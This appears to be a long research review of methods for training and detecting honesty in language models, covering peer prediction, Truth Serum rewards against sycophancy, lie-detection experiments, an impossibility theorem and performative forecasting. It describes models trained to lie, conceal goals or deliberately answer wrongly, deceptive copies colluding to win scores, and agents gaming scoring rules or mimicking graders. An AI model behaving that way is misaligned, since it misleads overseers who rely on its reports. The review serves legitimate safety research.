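*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses three roles. A source and a target answer the same question separately. An expert, which may be a much smaller model, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The source then earns the shared-information score described earlier, which is high when its answer raises the expert's estimate.

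To calculate the score, the researchers show the expert three past questions with both models' answers, presented as the work of two students, Alice and Bob. They then add the new question and Alice's answer, and record the probability the expert gives to Bob's exact words. The answers include the models' reasoning and typically run to 300–1,000 words, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the final answer does.

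Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. If all the models share a prior, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more on average. If the models' priors differ but come from one common distribution, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. With *n* participants and *m* experts, it is enough that

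m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here ε is the most anyone can gain by deviating, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, and L₀ limits how far priors can differ.

The second theorem assumes very large groups. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, or about 1.6 million of each if an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters. (Both figures are original calculations.) The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may work. However, the theorem doesn't cover the training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

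In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and told one copy to give false but convincing answers. The expert was the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM-135M. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

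The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It did better than models trained on direct ratings of the answers, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times larger. But three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so a deceptive answer usually differed from the others. The same training made little difference to a Llama that hadn't been trained to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can undo deceptive training, but it doesn't show that the reward makes an ordinary model more truthful.

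### A weak expert and a strong model

Qiu and colleagues also used the score to tell honest answers from deceptive ones without training any models. They prompted Gemma and Llama models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters to answer either honestly or deceptively, and used experts with 0.135 to 7 billion parameters. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked well when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

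Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer for itself, so the source's answer barely changes its forecast. A weak expert relies on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its forecast a lot and a deceptive one makes it much worse, which widens the gap between the two answers' scores.

Another of their experiments shows a drawback of a strong expert. It measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

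| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues point out that a continuous score can only correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label, but this limit would not make the correlation negative. They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one.

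But factors other than size also matter. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters judging a model with 1.5 billion, but an expert with 0.36 billion judging a model with 3 billion did almost as well.

The largest model in the study, Llama-3.1-405B, was scored but not trained. With Mistral-7B as the expert, it tended to score higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which tended to score higher than the 8-billion-parameter one. Across subjects, average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

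Whether the method rewards honesty also depends on how many of the other copies are deceptive. When Mistral-7B scored four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, honest answers scored higher if one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher if two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a copy that switched from deception to honesty usually gained even when most of the others were deceptive. Neither theorem rules out collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

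### The Truth Serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum to try to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. They gave one model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The Truth Serum scored the responses as if each came from a different survey respondent, and training reinforced the highest-scoring ones. The reward did not use the correct answers.

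The main model was SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. Before training, adding the user's opinion changed its answer on 23% of the 100 test questions. After training, it did so on 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included had risen from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tried each part of the score separately, and other rewards. The table gives the percentage-point changes when the trained model was asked only for an answer.

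| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full Truth Serum score | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |

The information score favours answers that are more common than predicted. Used alone, it made the model collapse onto a single answer. For example, suppose 48 of the 64 responses are "true", but all 64 predict that 60% will be. "True" then scores ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 and "false" scores ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47, so training would make "true" more common whether or not it is correct. The prediction score counters this by moving the predictions towards 75%, where both answers have an information score of zero.

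Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy falls because rarer answers earn extra reward. The Peer Truth Serum, which gives a higher reward for matching on rare answers, worked without any predictions. The Robust Truth Serum, which gives no extra reward for rare answers, failed despite its stronger guarantee for small groups.

The prediction score produced most of the improvement, which counts against this conjecture because that score ignores the response's own answer, apart from its small effect on the group's average. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis cannot explain this result. They suggest that the prompt itself may have discouraged agreement with the user by telling the model that it would be rewarded for answers that were more common than expected.

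The gains did not carry over to every model. On the same test, three of four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed their answers slightly more often after training. The fourth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points, but only after the researchers chose a version by hand based on accuracy. Their automatic rule had picked a version that always gave the same answer. All five models held their positions longer in conversations where a user kept pushing back, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

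Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on labelled examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion also took about one eightieth of the computation, and it reduced the changed answers by 23 points.

### Choosing answers without training

A Truth Serum score can also replace a majority vote, by selecting the answer with the highest score instead of the one with the most votes. Liu tested this in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* with four language models judging 871 code-review items. Every Truth Serum variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A smaller test, with 150 questions from three general benchmarks, showed the same pattern.

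Liu compared the methods with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. The p-values were between 0.0039 and 0.031, and the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An exact test would give these p-values if the Truth Serum and the majority vote disagreed on only six to nine items in each comparison and the majority vote was right every time. This is apparently what happened, since it also fits the one-point gap.

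Liu gives three reasons for the failure. Language models are not strategic agents, their shared pretraining data breaks the assumption of independent opinions, and their stated confidence is sampled text rather than a coherent probability. The lack of strategy matters less when developers train a model on the score, since training changes the model's answers much as a payment would change a person's. Shared pretraining is a problem whether or not the model is trained on the score.

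Every variant of the scores reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy, by 21% to 32% compared with majority vote. Liu attributes this improvement to the scores pulling extreme judgments towards the middle, which lowered accuracy but also reduced overconfidence.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested a related rule, Surprisingly Popular, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 40% of voters name The Hague as the seat of the Dutch government and 60% name Amsterdam, but the voters predicted, on average, that only 25% would name The Hague. The rule chooses The Hague. It works if some voters know the truth and expect the majority to be wrong.

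The researchers pooled 125 votes per question from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The rule gave no consistent gain on four sets of questions. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. This set is unusual because the models' accuracy on it was only 5.7%, which gives an advantage to a rule that goes against them. On the other sets, the opposite answer did no better than chance.

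*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes a variant called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses the correlations between models' answers and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The paper proves that this rule has an advantage over majority voting.

### "Surprisingly likely" answers

An earlier test used a single model instead of a group. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate answer by the ratio

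P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?").

The denominator is the answer's probability after a question mark with no question before it. "Amsterdam" is likely in many contexts, but "The Hague" is unlikely unless the question points to it, so using the ratio gives "The Hague" a better chance.

Goel applied this to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, and had GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models choose from the answers supplied with each question. The ratio beat the usual method, choosing the most probable answer, for all seven models. The largest gain was 24 points, for the 7-billion LLaMA-2, whose accuracy rose from 34% to 58%. (Goel's text attributes this gain to the 70-billion model, but the reported accuracies give that model a gain of 21 points.)

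Much of the gain for LLaMA-2 comes from the choice of baseline. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more words. Adjusting for length alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 54%, and the ratio scored only 4 points higher. For the largest GPT-2, adjusting for length made no difference, so the ratio kept its full 16-point gain.

The ratio also lowered scores on some kinds of question. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation, and from 86% to 29% on questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" In several of the categories where scores fell, the benchmark's correct answer is often "I have no comment." The ratio may rank that reply low because it could follow almost any question.

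Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Goel's test on later models. Liu and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used newer models, but with different rules that rely on several votes.

### Has anyone tested the bare bonus?

None of these studies trained a model on the unpredictability bonus alone. Two results come close, and neither settles whether the bonus would work.

An alternative to the ratio is to shortlist the most probable answers to a question and then choose the one with the lowest probability after a question mark alone. Goel found that a longer shortlist seemed to improve results on TruthfulQA. With a long enough shortlist, the question has almost no effect, and the method picks whichever answer is least expected in general. That works on TruthfulQA because its questions are designed so that the answers people expect are often false. Goel thought the method would do worse on other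 benchmarks and did not pursue it.

The other is the collapse of SmolLM3 under the information score. This score, ln(x̄/ȳ), includes a surprise bonus, −ln ȳ, which is larger for answers the group predicted less, but it also includes ln x̄, which rewards common answers. With the prediction score removed, training no longer improved the predictions. In the original proposal, the outside predictor keeps learning and so reduces the bonus for any habit it detects. The collapse therefore shows what can happen with a poor predictor, but it doesn't fairly test the bonus with a good one.

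A proper test would need a reporter with information that the outside predictor lacks, a predictor trained until it stops improving, and a way to check what the reporter believes.

### Accuracy and honesty

The experiments above mostly measured accuracy, although the rewards are meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured honesty more directly in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, so genuine errors are excluded. To establish what a model believes, they check that it has the relevant knowledge, for example by asking the same question without the pressure to lie.

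They used five settings, two with an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three with Claude models specially trained to lie or to hide what they could do. In one, Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm, but answered the same questions correctly otherwise. In another, a model followed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing about them. In a third, a model concealed a goal it had been trained to pursue.

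The most effective method was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the five settings, in which a model with deceptive instructions admits to them when asked. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on other data, such as code or web text, helped much less, so the gain did not come simply from models forgetting how they had learned to lie. The concealed goal was the hardest setting, where honesty fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting alone reached 10%.

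By this standard, Qiu and colleagues' training result is indirect evidence of honesty. Llama had given better answers before its deceptive training, and the training that repaired it didn't use the test questions, so the recovered accuracy probably reflects knowledge it already had. Mytsyk and colleagues' sycophancy test is more direct, because they asked each question with and without the user's opinion. But a model can also change its answer because it treats the opinion as evidence, and a model that gives the same answer to every question would pass the test. The tests that only select answers are weak evidence of honesty, since they don't separate lies from mistakes.

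No experiment has compared peer prediction with Anthropic's methods directly. Honesty fine-tuning needs examples of honest behaviour, while peer prediction needs other models that have the relevant information and mostly report it honestly. Finding such peers would be a serious obstacle in the cipher setting. A peer that can't read the cipher has no information about the hidden instruction. A copy of the lying model can read it but would give the same denial every time. Because that denial is completely predictable, neither a lie nor a confession would help an expert predict it, and both would score zero.

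## Can any reward based on behaviour guarantee honesty?

Each reward discussed so far has its own weaknesses, and Friedl and colleagues consider whether any better reward could work. They state in their abstract that no training strategy based only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. The theorem itself has an extra condition, which determines whether it covers the unpredictability bonus.

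### The weather reporter as a diagram

The paper uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These diagrams show what causes what in a situation where an agent makes decisions. Circles stand for chance variables (facts about the environment), squares for decisions, and diamonds for utilities, the quantities that training rewards. An arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. All other arrows run from cause to effect, and the arrows never form a loop.

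In the weather example, the agent receives a question Q and a report of temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃), then chooses an answer D. The developers have the same report, so the utility U can be 1 for a correct answer about a measurement and 0 for a wrong one. Sunshine (Y) affects the measurements, so an arrow runs from Y to each of them. But nobody measures sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to D or U. The agent can infer from a warm, dry report that the sun was probably out, but the developers can't make the reward depend directly on whether it was.

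The theorem uses these definitions:

- A variable is **observable** for a party if that party has direct access to it when deciding, and **latent** otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle, who saw it through a telescope in 1846.
- An agent is **robustly capable** if its way of answering earns the highest possible expected utility under every change in the environment's probabilities, such as a switch to reports from a hotter country. It is robustly capable *on the training distributions* if this holds for the conditions available in training.
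- A **training strategy** has three parts: an objective that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns a starting agent and the data into a trained agent.
- **Honest** keeps its earlier meaning: the answer states the agent's own best guess.

### The theorem and its proof

The paper represents the graders as an evaluator, which may be a person or a program. The evaluator scores an answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes, so the human simulator is one example.

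Suppose the training objective is the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on a distribution outside them. By the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. The same answers achieve both as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. An agent that always matches the evaluator gives training answers that are the best possible by either standard, so an indifferent strategy may output that agent. The agent would also repeat any mistake the evaluator makes.

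For example, developers might use an engineer's labels to train an agent to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. These two strategies give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

This proof relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that training may output any agent with a perfect score. Under that assumption, a single dishonest agent with a perfect score is enough to rule out a guarantee of honesty. A companion theorem doesn't need indifference. It shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

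### When truthful and honest answers coincide

Friedl and colleagues' result that a capable, well-informed agent is honest exactly when it is truthful depends on these conditions:

- The agent's observations always settle the question, so that one value has probability 1.
- The agent is capable enough, meaning that it loses very little expected utility compared with the best possible agent, even when conditions change.
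- The best way of answering depends on the environment's probabilities, and the answers affect nothing in the environment except the utility.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. It relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that loses little utility must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. If the true value has probability 1 in reality, a sufficiently accurate model assigns it a probability above 1/2, so the agent's best guess is correct.

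A football referee can make an honest but false call in two ways. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will sometimes be wrong because the available information doesn't settle the matter. If the linesmen are always right but the referee wrongly believes they have taken bribes, the information is sufficient and the mistake comes from the referee's model.

### Does the theorem cover the unpredictability bonus?

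Friedl and colleagues don't discuss the bonus, so what follows is an original application of their definitions. A developer can calculate the bonus from the picture and the answer alone, so it can be part of a training strategy. (The utility in a diagram is a fixed function, so the definitions fit best once the developer has frozen the outside predictor.)

Indifference is the harder condition to check. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the strategy's algorithm may output either one, whatever agent it starts from. The paper's only example of a strategy that isn't indifferent keeps running until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. A bonus that favours one capable agent over another could also break indifference, depending on how the developers use it.

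Suppose the developer uses the bonus only to choose between reporters with perfect grades, and measures it only on scenes that the graders judge correctly. The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers in those scenes, so they get the same bonus, and the theorem applies. The same is true of any other reward calculated from answers in those scenes.

If the developer instead adds the bonus to the grades in those scenes, the objective is no longer the evaluator's best guess, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But the result is no better. With grades of 1 and 0 and λ at 0.364, the best reporter under the exponential formula gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time, even though the graders can see the truth.

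The bonus's supporters need a version that also applies in scenes the graders can't judge. In those scenes, the honest reporter earns a bonus and the simulator doesn't, so the strategy doesn't reward them equally. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this version.

However, the proof still works with any other dishonest reporter that earns the same reward as the honest one throughout training. Such a reporter could answer correctly whenever people can check, and otherwise either draw its answers from a seed in the world model's state or give the opposite of the truth. A strategy that is indifferent between reporters with equal rewards may output the dishonest reporter instead of the honest one.

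Here too, the honest reporter can at best tie. If nobody grades the hard scenes, reporting a fair coin flip earns more than reporting honestly, so every reporter that maximises the reward is dishonest. This resembles the companion theorem, in which dishonesty is guaranteed, not just possible.

A developer could also train a reporter in some other way and use the outside predictor only to accept or reject its reports. The theorem doesn't apply to this filter because it isn't a training strategy, but a random report of theft can still pass it.

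### Does it cover peer prediction?

Peer-prediction scores also depend only on answers. In scenes that the graders judge correctly, the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers and get the same score from any peer. The theorem therefore applies to any strategy that measures the score only in those scenes.

In harder scenes, an independent peer that knows about the diamond lets the score separate the honest reporter from both the simulator and the seeded sampler, so the theorem doesn't apply. A reporter that inverts its answers in the hard scenes still ties with the honest one if the developer estimates the score's probabilities from the reports. If the developer instead fixes those probabilities in advance, as Miller and colleagues do, the inverted answers no longer fit them and score worse in the vault. This version has the strongest case for falling outside the theorem, but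 it requires the right probabilities and a peer that already reports honestly.

Friedl and colleagues raise a different objection to such schemes. A payment scheme gives an agent with fixed goals a reason to reveal what it knows in a particular situation. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the seller has to hand the object over. Eliciting latent knowledge requires training that leaves the agent honest even when it receives no payment, as when people use a finished language model.

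Peer prediction may fail to produce an honest agent even when honesty earns the highest score. An honest agent and one that has learned to maximise the score may give the same answers throughout training, then different answers once the scoring stops. The impossibility theorem rests on a more general lemma that covers this case. If two goals fit the training equally well but conflict elsewhere, a training strategy that may output any capable agent may output one with the wrong goal.

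### Likely honesty and access to internals

The theorem implies that training *may* produce a simulator, but doesn't give a probability. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 99 of 100 runs would be consistent with it. Indifference also depends on what the developers know, so they could rule it out by learning how training tends to generalise. Anthropic's honesty fine-tuning is evidence of such tendencies because it reduced lying in settings unrelated to its training examples, though many of the models still lied.

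The theorem also does not cover methods that examine a model's internal activations, because the training data it considers contain only rewards and what the developers observe, including the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a testbed for these methods by fine-tuning language models to make systematic errors if and only if "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Researchers can then look for activations that track the truth while the model's answer is wrong.

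But access to activations doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose developers train a probe, a small model that reads activations, on labels that people can check. A probe that detects the model's estimate of what people believe would fit those labels just as well as one that detects what the model itself believes. The developers would need some other reason to expect the probe to detect the model's own beliefs.

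### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Another response is to stop grading answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that training a system to be honest requires changing only the training objective and how the data are processed.

The change to the data separates facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made the claim. Only direct measurements, computational results and proofs enter the data as facts. In training, the predictor also estimates whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why someone made it. A user can then ask "Is this true?" separately from "Would someone say this?" In the vault, the direct translator answers the first question and the human simulator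 answers the second.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of initial beliefs and updating them on the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities and does not adjust its answers to achieve anything. The impossibility paper defines honesty differently, by comparing an answer with the agent's own beliefs.

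Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on what happened when people used them. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of that harm beyond a set threshold even with the guardrail:

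probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000 (both invented figures), the probability would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The bound therefore concerns large-scale harm, which would not normally include a single dishonest answer about a diamond.

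The argument for the design depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can build software that separates facts from claims reliably. The paper gives requirements for it but no algorithm.
- With enough data, the best explanations of what people say include facts about the world.
- Sentences keep their intended meaning when the predictor answers questions that nobody can check.
- With enough computation, the predictor gets close to the Bayesian posterior on the questions users ask.
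- Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

The impossibility paper states that its results "likewise apply" to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing a 2025 description of the design but giving no separate proof. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers.) Whether the claim holds for the newer version depends on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the Bayesian posterior minimises, including on questions people can't check. If developers could build such an objective and training reached its minimum, no alternative would score as well as the posterior, and the theorem's indifference condition would fail.

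The ambiguity could return if the predictor took "the diamond is safe" to mean "a well-informed person would conclude that the diamond is safe". Bengio and colleagues reply that such a hidden meaning would take longer to describe and would fit the full range of measurements, paraphrases and contradictions less well. This argument resembles the penalty on complicated reporters, to which Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample, but the varied data constrain Scientist AI further.

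*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. One objection is that the system is supposed to predict the world without being able to model itself. This doesn't apply to the 2026 design, which requires the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the predictor's internal state could contain beliefs that it can't express in words. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the resulting guarantee as one-sided, in that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That might be enough for a guardrail, which can refuse to act when it is unsure, but a system that knows where the diamond is could still give no useful answer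 to someone who asks.

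## What if the report changes the thing it predicts?

In the vault, nothing the reporter says can move the diamond. But someone might ask an agent what it will do later, or ask about events that react to its answer. A published forecast of a bank run can start one, and an agent that has written down what it will probably do may act differently as a result. Honest reporting then involves a second fixed point, between the report and the event it predicts, in addition to the one between the reporter and the outside predictor.

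As before, f(p) is the probability the agent gives the event after announcing the forecast *p*. The forecast is honest if f(p) = p.

Here is an original example. An agent forecasts how likely it is to ask a person for approval before finishing a task. The forecast stays in the agent's notes, and a higher forecast makes asking more likely:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Setting f(p) = p gives an honest forecast of 0.6. If the agent announces 0.6, it will ask for approval in 60% of such tasks.

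Developers can reward forecasts with a strictly proper scoring rule. If the forecast can't affect the event, the honest forecast has the best expected score under such a rule, and every other forecast does worse. One example is squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split its average into two parts:

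expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the forecast's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. In the example, the sum simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the loss always falls as the forecast rises.

| Forecast | Probability after the forecast | Error part | Variance part | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
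| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 (best paid) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The highest-scoring agent says it is certain to ask for approval, then asks only 80% of the time. Its forecast is wrong by 0.2, but it has made its behaviour more predictable, and the lower variance raises its score by more than the error reduces it. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, has the same problem in a milder form. Under that score, the highest-scoring forecast is about 0.82, and the event then has a probability of about 0.71.

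### How far forecasts stray from honesty

A continuous f always has at least one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, by Banach's theorem, it has only one if changing the forecast always changes f(p) by at most L times as much, for some L below 1. In the approval example, L is 0.5.

Without that condition, there can be several forecasts that would each come true if published. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true. This report calculated from their formula that, under squared-error scoring, the AI gets its best expected score by forecasting that a run is certain, rather than by giving any of those three forecasts. Forecasting a certain run makes the actual probability about 0.95.

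Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can go wrong in this way, even when there is only one honest forecast. If every forecast came true, the expected score under such a rule would be a curve that bends upwards, so the agent could raise its expected score from any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 by moving in at least one direction. If the forecast's influence is slightly weaker, so that only one forecast comes true, a more extreme forecast loses only a little of its advantage and still has a higher expected score than the honest one.

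Such cases are not rare exceptions. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, any best-paid forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, the rate at which the forecast moves the event's probability. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version: if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a best-paid forecast of this kind is honest is zero.

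The error shrinks as the agent's influence weakens. With squared-error scoring and a yes-or-no event, the error of a forecast p is at most L × |p − 1/2|. In the approval example, this limit is 0.25 for the forecast of 1, and the actual error is 0.2. If the slope were 0.25 instead of 0.5, with the honest forecast still at 0.6, the agent would do best by announcing 0.65, and the event would then have a probability of 0.6125.

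Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated ways for the forecast to affect them. On average, the highest-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about and 0.15 from the honest forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. These are toy models with linear effects, so the figures show only that the errors can be substantial.

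For yes-or-no events, a developer who knows a limit on L can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. An original example of the kind of rule they use pays

e^(50p) × (0.02 + y − p),

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the approval example, the agent does best by announcing 0.62, and the event then has a probability of 0.61. However, the same small error costs the agent about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such small errors must have stakes that vary enormously. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L.

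### The opposite of an unpredictability bonus

An agent scored on its forecasts gains by making the world more predictable. An unpredictability bonus rewards the reverse, as an original comparison shows.

Suppose the agent has full control over whether it asks for approval. Under squared error, it can get a loss of zero by always announcing that it will ask and then asking. Under the unpredictability bonus, it can flip a hidden coin before each task to decide whether to ask, report the decision, and then follow it. Every report is honest and true, and each one scores 1 bit. If the agent asked in nine tasks out of ten instead, honest reports would score only 0.469 bits. The bonus therefore encourages erratic behaviour even in an agent that never lies.

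The effect could be worse in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's reporter doesn't choose the system's actions, but a developer could use the same reward to train a single agent that both guards the diamond and reports on it. With the earlier figures, an honest agent that lets thieves succeed in one of every ten cases where the picture looks normal gets an average reward of 0.938. If it stops every theft and the graders keep the same standards, its average falls to 0.900, because "safe" is now a predictable answer.

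The two incentives can cancel if the bonus is exactly the right size. Subtracting the outcome's variance from the expected squared error leaves only (p − f(p))². In the approval example, this is 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for a forecast of 1. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an estimate of this remainder. If *n* separate events follow the same forecast and a fraction m of them happen, the estimated loss is

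(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The estimate is correct on average for any *n* of at least 2, so an agent that cares about its average score does best by forecasting honestly. A developer could use it for a task that an agent repeats many times. It would not work for a single bank run, because there is no second outcome. The estimate also gives every honest forecast an expected loss of zero, so the agent in the bank example has no reason to prefer a forecast of 0.1 to one of 0.9.

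Every score of this kind can be calculated only if someone eventually observes the outcome. In the vault's hard cases, nobody finds out whether the diamond was there, so none of these methods could replace the outside predictor.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Another remedy is to train the agent on its errors without giving it credit for influencing the outcome. Ordinary training adjusts a model using the gradient, which describes how a small change in the model would change its loss. A stop-gradient treats some quantity as fixed when the gradient is calculated. Treutlein and Hudson apply one to f(p), the event's probability, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

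In the approval example, suppose the current forecast is 1. Under the full calculation, lowering the forecast would raise the loss because the event would become less predictable, so training leaves the forecast at 1. With a stop-gradient, training treats the event's probability as fixed at 0.8 and lowers the forecast towards it. Lowering the forecast also lowers the probability, and the two meet at 0.6. If the developer instead replaced the forecast with the latest probability at each step, a forecast of 0 would become 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, halving the distance to 0.6 each time.

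Treutlein and Hudson show that this procedure can settle only on honest forecasts. If it starts near an honest forecast and moves in small steps, it converges to that forecast when f and the scoring rule are smooth and the slope of f there is below 1. Fully replacing the forecast at each step requires a slope between −1 and 1. Training on historical records has a similar effect without any special instruction, because a new forecast can't change what has already happened.

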